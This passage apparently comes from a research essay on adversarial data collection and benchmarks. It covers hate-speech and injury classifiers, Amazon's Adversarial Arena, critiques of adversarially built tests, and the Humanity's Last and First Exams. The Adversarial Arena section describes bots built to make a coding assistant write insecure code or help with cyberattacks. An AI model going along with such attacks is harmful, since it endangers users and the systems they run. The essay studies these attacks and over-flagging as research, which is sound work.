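| Test | Original classifier | Ordinary messages added | Adversarial messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3% | 82.1% | 78.0% |
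| Ordinary messages | 68.1% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
| Adversarial messages, round 1 | 0.0% | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial messages, round 2 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial messages, round 3 | 0.0% | 13.7% | 59.9% |

The zeros are by design. Adversarial training greatly improved results on adversarial messages and somewhat worsened them on other messages, similar to its effect on question answering.

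Some of the benefit carried over to later attacks. A classifier trained on only the first 1,000 adversarial messages scored 32.1% on the third round, compared with 12.3% for one trained on 1,000 ordinary messages. Workers in that round faced a stronger model and had to find subtler ways to be offensive, so the gain, though modest, was against attacks unlike those in training.

A bigger change in the type of attack undid part of the progress. Workers could earn up to five points per session by fooling the model, and their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Dinan and colleagues then let workers write replies within a conversation, where a remark can be harmless on its own but hurtful as an answer to what came before. The average rose to 2.89, even though workers faced the most robust classifier so far. Retraining on these replies helped, but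 the model also needed the earlier messages as input. It scored 66.4% with them and 59.0% without.

The adversarial data also made the classifier flag too many harmless comments. On the Wikipedia comments, its precision fell from 85.3% to 71.4%, while its recall rose from 81.5% to 86.1%. It caught a few more offensive comments but raised about two and a half times as many false alarms. Adding ordinary messages lowered precision only to 82.2%.

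The makeup of the training data may explain this. Workers wrote only offensive messages, and the researchers took the harmless ones from an existing collection of friendly chats. Nobody wrote harmless messages that looked offensive, which would have helped the classifier learn to tell the two apart. The ordinary data had the same gap, but 18% of its offensive messages contained profanity, a fairly reliable sign of offensiveness. In the adversarial rounds, only 1% to 3% did. The classifier had to learn from vaguer signs, which harmless comments are more likely to share. For example, the word "not" appeared in 9.8% of the third-round messages and 2.8% of the ordinary ones.

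### Hate speech

In *Learning from the Worst*, twenty trained annotators produced 41,255 entries over four rounds, 54% of them hateful and the rest harmless. In the last three rounds, half the entries were edited copies of other entries, nearly all changed just enough to reverse the label.

The share of entries that fooled the current model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. The lack of progress in the last round may be misleading because the annotators were getting better at fooling the model. They also received different guidance each round and, for instance, drew on real hateful content from the internet in the last two.

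The project shows that over-flagging can be temporary. After training on the first round's data, the model correctly classified 91% of the hateful examples in the HateCheck test but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share of harmless examples than the project's starting model got right. After two more rounds, it correctly classified 95% of the hateful examples and 93% of the harmless ones. The edited pairs probably helped, because they included harmless text that was almost identical to hateful text.

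Results on the fourth round's test suggest the same thing. The model's F1 score was 60.9% both before and after training on the first round's data. It rose to 74.8% with the second round's data, the first to include edited pairs, and to 76.0% with the third's. But the researchers also gave the second round's data much more weight in training, and they did not train a model without the edited pairs. The gain could come from the editing, the adversarial writing or the weighting.

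HateCheck was not a fully independent test of new attacks. In the second round, annotators received a list of known weaknesses of hate speech classifiers, and HateCheck tests for many of them. The training data also contained 21 entries that matched HateCheck examples exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Moreover, a high score shows only that a model lacks certain weaknesses, not that it works well on real posts, as the German project by Goldzycher and colleagues illustrated.

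### The injury classifier

Ziegler and his colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used a harmless task to stand in for a dangerous one. A language model added one sentence to short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any addition in which a character got hurt. The researchers treated a missed injury as a catastrophic failure.

The first classifier trained on 166,210 story excerpts with continuations, most of them written by a language model. The researchers then added three kinds of adversarial examples:

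- Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples without help.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' examples, which produced 12,514 more.
- Contractors wrote 4,904 using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

Each time, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary examples, so the training set stayed the same size. The table compares the first and last classifiers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

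| | Ordinary data only | With all adversarial data |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a failure, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Minutes to find a failure, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Injuries missed in a random test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time people needed to fool the classifier, with or without the tool, and had no visible effect on ordinary accuracy. One intermediate classifier missed three injuries and blocked 27.0% of harmless continuations, and the other missed two and blocked 27.8%, so there was no lasting increase in over-flagging. All the classifiers already blocked text very readily. This did little harm here, because the system could generate another continuation when the classifier blocked one, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as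 the unfiltered ones. A chatbot that refused a quarter of harmless requests, however, would be much less useful.

The random test was too small to show whether rare failures had become rarer. A classifier that misses two injuries on average in a test this size will miss none about one time in seven by chance, so even a tenfold improvement would have been hard to detect. Two misses in the test's 100,033 excerpts would equal about 2,000 in 100 million, so the remaining failures would matter at the scale the researchers had in mind.

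### What a longer search does and does not show

The time people need to find a failure depends on which failures they think to look for. Suppose there are several kinds, and people find each kind *i* at its own average rate λᵢ per hour. If the finds are independent, the average time to the next one is

*T* = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

With the tool, *T* rose from 13 to 26 minutes, so the total rate at which testers found failures fell from about 4.6 an hour to 2.3. Training may have made every kind of failure half as easy to find, or it may have removed one common kind and left the others unchanged. A kind that none of the testers thinks of has a rate of zero, so it doesn't affect *T* before or after training. It can still occur in use if an ordinary input triggers it or someone else thinks of it.

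The study offers some evidence that the result depended on who was searching. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, such as continuations that only hinted at an injury, especially against the more robust classifiers. In samples of ten, the failures they found in the last classifier seemed somewhat less serious than those in the first. But serious failures remained. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found failures involving direct injury, partly because they had different strategies.

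The attacks in the final test also resembled those in training, since the last classifier had learned from thousands of examples written with the same tool. That classifier may have become better at recognising the tool's typical output without becoming much more reliable elsewhere. However, some robustness did transfer between types of attack. People using the tool took longer to fool classifiers trained only on unaided examples, or on those plus the paraphrases, than to fool the first classifier. Attacks that fooled the last classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests training had not created many new weaknesses.

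Even at 26 minutes per failure, one contractor could find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day, when the aim was to have none. Ziegler and colleagues thought many of the failures came from the limited ability of their model, which was small even for 2022. Larger models would probably miss fewer injuries, but the researchers expected the basic problem to remain.

### Amazon's Adversarial Arena

In a more recent project, people built systems to write attacks instead of writing the attacks themselves. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, April 2026) describes a competition that Amazon organised between ten university teams. Five teams built bots that tried to get a coding assistant to produce insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The other five started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and tried to make it resist. They could retrain it and add small filters before and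 after it. Four tournaments produced 19,683 usable conversations of up to five exchanges each.

A program first checked the assistant's code for security flaws. If it found none, three human experts voted on whether the assistant had gone along with a malicious request. The paper reports votes for 3,900 conversations, and in 593 of these the majority decided that the attack had succeeded. Of those decisions, 62% were split, compared with 21% of the decisions against the attacker. The attacks judged successful therefore included a high proportion of debatable cases, as did the apparent errors in ANLI.

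Attackers lost points for repeating themselves, and defenders lost points if their assistant became less useful. The scoring rules multiplied a defender's success rate by the fourth power of its usefulness, so a system that kept 90% of its usefulness kept only 66% of its score. The rules did not stop attackers from concentrating on the easiest weakness. By the later tournaments, most attackers were focusing on insecure code, which was easier to elicit than help with cyberattacks.

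To test the data, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023, on two selections of conversations:

| | Before | After | Conversations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 72.6% | 86.0% | 9,942 |
| Malicious requests refused | 57.1% | 73.9% | 13,336 |

The gains of 18.47% and 29.42% that Goyal and colleagues report are relative to the starting scores and amount to 13.4 and 16.8 percentage points. Both benchmarks existed before the competition, so the improvement was not limited to the teams' own attacks. But the prompts deal with the same kinds of security problem, and the benchmarks do not test whether the model would withstand a determined attacker with a new approach.

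The competition suggests that defences worked best against attacks the defenders had already seen. Attackers' rankings changed considerably between tournaments. Goyal and colleagues suspected that successful attackers had revealed their best ideas, which defenders then learned to block.

It is also unclear how much the competition contributed to the model's improvement. The researchers kept only conversations in which the assistant behaved safely, so the model learned mostly from good answers to failed attacks. Good answers to ordinary security questions might have worked as well, but the researchers did not compare the two.

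Goyal and colleagues tested the competing assistants on harmless coding tasks but reported no such results for the fine-tuned Mistral model. A model that refused every request would score 100% on the refusal benchmark, so the Mistral model's score could partly reflect a greater tendency to refuse in general.

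## Are tests written to fool one model fair to others?

A test written to fool one model is usually hard for other models too, but hardest for the model the writers attacked and often for its close relatives. Such a test can reveal real weaknesses, but it is a poor way to rank models, because a model can score well just by making different mistakes from the target. Tests that keep only the questions several models miss spread this disadvantage across those models. They also tend to collect questions whose official answers are wrong, which can lower the scores of later, better models.

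### The case against adversarial tests

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that ordinary benchmarks were failing. Models had matched or passed human scores on many of them, yet still made errors that experts could easily find. But they argued that collecting a model's errors would not solve the problem, whether people write new examples or algorithms filter old ones.

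A model will score low on a test made of its own errors, however good it is at the task. The test also leaves out anything the model already does well. If the model never fails on passive sentences, the test will have no examples that depend on the passive, and a later model that can't handle passives won't lose any points for it. The test may then no longer measure the ability its designers intended to test.

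Bowman and Dahl also worried that a new model can top the leaderboard for such a test by making different errors from the target model, even if it doesn't make fewer. Developers could even avoid the target's pretraining data on purpose so that the two models wouldn't share the same odd mistakes.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. If a test contains all of a target's errors and nothing else, another model's score on it is

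score = 1 − (share of all cases that both models get wrong) / (share that the target gets wrong)

Suppose the target is wrong on 10% of all cases:

| Model | Accuracy on all cases | Cases that it and the target both get wrong | Score on the adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Improved target, with half its errors fixed | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Unrelated model, independent errors | 90% | 1% | 90% |
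| Weaker unrelated model, independent errors | 80% | 2% | 80% |

The weakest of the four models scores 30 points higher than the best. Real models share more errors than this because some cases are hard for all of them, so the distortion should be smaller in practice.

Bowman and Dahl preferred ordinary test sets with broader coverage, more reliable labels and many more examples. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They estimated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million.

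They did see a use for competitions that compare how hard it is for people to fool each of several models. No model is at a special disadvantage, because each faces its own attackers. Bartolo and colleagues did something similar in their study of synthetic questions, where crowdworkers attacked models trained on different data.

### The reply from Dynabench

In the Dynabench paper, Kiela and colleagues responded to similar objections. They expected examples testing lost skills to reappear in the data, because the next round of writers could easily fool a new model that had forgotten those skills. They recommended combining adversarial examples with ordinary ones, preferably from natural sources, so that an evaluation covers both the average and the worst case. They answered critics who asked how to compare results on a changing benchmark by pointing out that annual translation competitions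 also change their test sets, and researchers accept that scores from different years aren't comparable.

They expected a mixture of good target models to make a test reasonably fair to future models, though they couldn't guarantee it. They also noted that ANLI scores didn't differ dramatically between models, and took this as a sign that dependence on the target model was not yet a serious problem.

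The argument about lost skills is convincing as long as people keep attacking each new model. It doesn't apply to a fixed test set that researchers reuse for years, which is how most of them use ANLI. In a 2022 talk, *Rethinking Benchmarking in AI*, Kiela still listed the naturalness of adversarial data and the use of several target models as questions that needed more work.

### Eighteen models as filters

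In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice of target model matters. Paying people to write a new test against each of many models would have cost too much, so they mainly used AFLite, the filtering algorithm described earlier. They applied it to the test examples of MNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice commonsense datasets, using each of 18 models as the filter, and scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

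Stronger filters produced harder tests for almost every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MNLI examples. After the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, had filtered them, no model scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

The models' ranking changed with the filter, especially on MNLI and SNLI. When a model was tested on data filtered by a copy of the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which had little room to fall, and no model rose.

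Some of this instability is noise. On the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, the 18 models all scored between 35% and 45%, so neighbouring models in the ranking were on average only about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 examples, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is enough to reorder many of them. Even before any filtering, the six best models were within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI. But noise should raise scores as often as it lowers them, so it can't explain why models consistently did worse on tests filtered by related models.

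Phang and colleagues also measured how much people agreed on the labels, using the five judgments that MNLI and SNLI record for each test example. Agreement was consistently high on the examples that the filters removed first, and it fell on the remaining examples as the filters became stronger. The remaining examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the researchers couldn't tell which. Comparisons between models therefore depended on the examples that people disagreed about most. The researchers suggested collecting more labels for such examples and asking models to predict the spread of human answers instead of a single correct one.

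The evidence on tests written by people is thinner but supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained the models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI. About half did no better than guessing on the first round, and all but the largest DeBERTa models did no better than guessing on the second and third. RoBERTa-Large, which writers had tried to fool in those two rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, another name for the *Beat the AI* questions, tests written to fool stronger models were again harder for every model, and there were signs that they were hardest for the models they targeted.

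Human writers had tried to fool only two of the 18 models, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about adversarial collection. They advised researchers to test a wide range of models and never to judge a test's difficulty by the model used to build it.

### Questions about images

*Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* gives a clearer view of the target's disadvantage. Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) showed crowdworkers a photo and had them ask questions that the winner of a 2020 competition would answer incorrectly. Other people checked that the model was wrong and that the question could be answered from the photo. Ten more people then supplied answers. Workers wrote 75,669 questions, of which 28,522 (37.7%) passed the check as model errors. The resulting dataset is called AdVQA, and the ordinary one it builds on is VQA v2:

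| | Ordinary questions (VQA v2) | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8% | 91.2% |
| The copy that workers attacked | 73.6% | 10.3% |
| New copy of the same architecture | 71.4% | 26.6% |
| UNITER-Large | 73.6% | 26.9% |
| VisualBERT | 70.4% | 28.7% |
| MMBT | 58.0% | 26.7% |
| M4C, which can read text in photos | 67.7% | 33.5% |
| BERT, given only the question | 39.5% | 26.9% |

The attacked copy scored 16 points lower than a new copy with a different random seed, a larger gap than reseeding produced for BERT on *Beat the AI*. Part of the difference may arise because the researchers picked the version of each of the other models that did best on AdVQA's validation questions, which they couldn't do for a model that had already served as the target.

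The new copy of the attacked model did about as well as unrelated models, so AdVQA doesn't seem to single out one architecture, apart from the copy that was attacked. However, it barely separates good models from bad ones. MMBT was more than 15 points behind UNITER-Large on ordinary questions but almost level with it on AdVQA. BERT did equally well without receiving the photo. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 27.4%.

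Only M4C stood out. Many AdVQA questions require reading text in the photo, such as the brand name on a television. The target model couldn't do this, and workers apparently exploited this weakness. M4C's lead reflects a useful skill, but the target's weakness determined how much that skill affected the scores.

AdVQA also shows that adversarial questions don't have to be contentious, since people agreed with each other more often on these questions than on ordinary ones. Sheng and colleagues suggested that workers may have written more specific questions because they had to decide clearly whether the model was wrong. The checks probably also helped by removing questions that had several possible answers or didn't depend on the photo.

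### Hard for models and easy for people

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, proposed a measure of whether a question is harder for models than for people. Their AdvScore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question at the same time. The probability that a person or model answers a question correctly is

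p = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The remaining term, γ, describes how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The score for a question is then

AdvScore = μ(1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

- μ is the margin between people and models. It is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of the group.
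- κ is a bonus between 0 and 1 for questions that separate test-takers well. The researchers define it through the area under a curve, but for this formula the area equals γ, so κ = 1 − e^(−γ).
- δ is a penalty for disagreement among the most skilled people, measured by how much their probabilities of answering correctly vary.

Suppose γ is 1, a skilled person's ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and a skilled model's ability is one unit below it. Their probabilities of answering correctly are 73% and 27%, so μ is 0.46. The bonus κ is 0.63. If δ is 0.1, the AdvScore is 0.46 × 1.63 / 1.1, or about 0.68. A negative score means models are more likely than people to answer the question correctly.

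The advantage over a simple success rate is clearest for ambiguous questions. "What is a capital of Georgia?" could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi, so even experts will often give the "wrong" answer. A hard but clear question might have the same success rate, though skilled people would do better on it than others. For the ambiguous question, γ is close to zero, everyone's probability is close to 50%, and the margin disappears. The penalty δ adds almost nothing because the probabilities hardly vary.

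The researchers collected answers from people and from ten models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on four datasets. The first is their own set of trivia questions, AdvQA, which has no connection with the visual AdVQA. TrickMe is the set of Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can*:

| Dataset | Margin μ | Bonus κ | Penalty δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
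| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 (fact-checking) | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle (two-step factual questions) | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

When Sung and colleagues recalculated AdvScore with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024, TrickMe's score fell sharply. The scores for FM2 and Bamboogle were negative from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score declined least, but they had used AdvScore to reward its writers, so its high score is partly a result of how the dataset was designed.

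AdvScore lets researchers retire a test once it is no longer harder for newer models than for people. It also uses a group of models, so it depends less on the quirks of any one. But it can only score the questions a test contains, so it can't detect skills the test leaves out, which concerned Bowman and Dahl.

### What remains of ANLI's difficulty

In 2021, Kiela and colleagues cited ANLI as a test on which GPT-3 barely beat guessing. More recently, in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on it and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. These models have little in common with the BERT and RoBERTa models that ANLI's writers tried to fool, yet they scored 10 and 16 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI, so ANLI's difficulty can't come only from the quirks of the models it targeted. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and stronger models would probably do better.

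Some of the remaining errors must come from the labels. The linguist who annotated ANLI's development sets thought more than one label was reasonable for about 5% of the examples. A model that chose the official label for half of these would lose two to three percentage points of accuracy, a small part of GPT-4o's 28.6% error rate.

The true share of ambiguous examples could be much higher, since a second expert often disagreed about which ones were ambiguous. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several entailment datasets. If that were true of ANLI, ambiguity would, by the same reasoning, account for ten points of lost accuracy, about a third of GPT-4o's errors.

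### Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmark designers have since applied the same kind of selection to much harder questions. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues recruited nearly 1,000 experts to write questions at the limits of academic knowledge, with a prize fund of $500,000. The organisers tested each question on several leading models before it could be submitted, and rejected it if the models answered correctly or, for multiple-choice questions, if they did better on average than guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed this screening. Expert reviewers then helped reduce them to a public set of 2,500.

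The four models used to screen every question scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues described the low scores as "partially by design". Grok 2, which was not used in the screening, scored only 3.0%, so the questions were also hard for a model they had not been screened against. The model o3-mini, also not used in the screening, scored 13.4% on the questions without images.

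The screening models scored above zero because their answers vary from one try to the next. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering each question in a group correctly. It will fail the screening on about 80% of the questions, but if it tries those again, it will get about 20% of them right without having improved. Phan and colleagues left such questions in and warned that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

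Screening for questions that models fail also favors questions with wrong official answers. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the screening. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts involved a wrong official answer and all of these passed. They would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 16%. Expert review should remove some of them, but it would have to catch most to bring the rate back down to 3%.

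Later audits suggest that many wrong answers remained in the exam. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of its physics questions, chosen because they require several steps of reasoning, and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. A physicist who answered all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84%. The error rate may differ in other subjects. The reviewers reported the errors to the organisers.

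Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. A few of them made little difference when models scored below 10%, but they account for most of the apparent errors of a model that can solve nearly every sound question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found flawed questions, answers or grading in all six physics benchmarks that its experts audited, and concluded that these flaws substantially understate what current models can do. On the corrected sets, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in four tries.

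### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), released in November, uses easy questions instead of hard ones. Most people can do its tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photo that have no steam. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 groups, each with an initial question and three close variations.

To qualify, an initial question had to cause at least one error when five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each tried it four times. This filter is much weaker than the one for *Humanity's Last Exam*, and it can let through questions that all five models nearly always answer correctly. If each model had a 97% chance of getting a question right on each try, the question would still have a 46% chance of causing at least one error in 20 tries.

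The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variations in a group. Some drop is unavoidable, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries in a row right only 89% of the time. Still, the stricter score matters to anyone who wants to use a model without checking its work. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

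*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4%. OpenAI released that model months after the researchers had chosen the initial questions, so it was not on the panel. It may have led because it is more reliable or because nobody selected questions for its errors. Retesting the panel models on new, unfiltered questions of the same kind would help separate the two explanations.

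Even a weak filter removes the questions that every panel model always answers correctly, so a later model could lose one of those basic skills without any effect on its score. The scores also don't estimate how often models fail at simple tasks, because the initial questions had already caused at least one failure. The same selection will affect any additions from the public contest that accompanied the launch. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the contest offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that leading models still get wrong.
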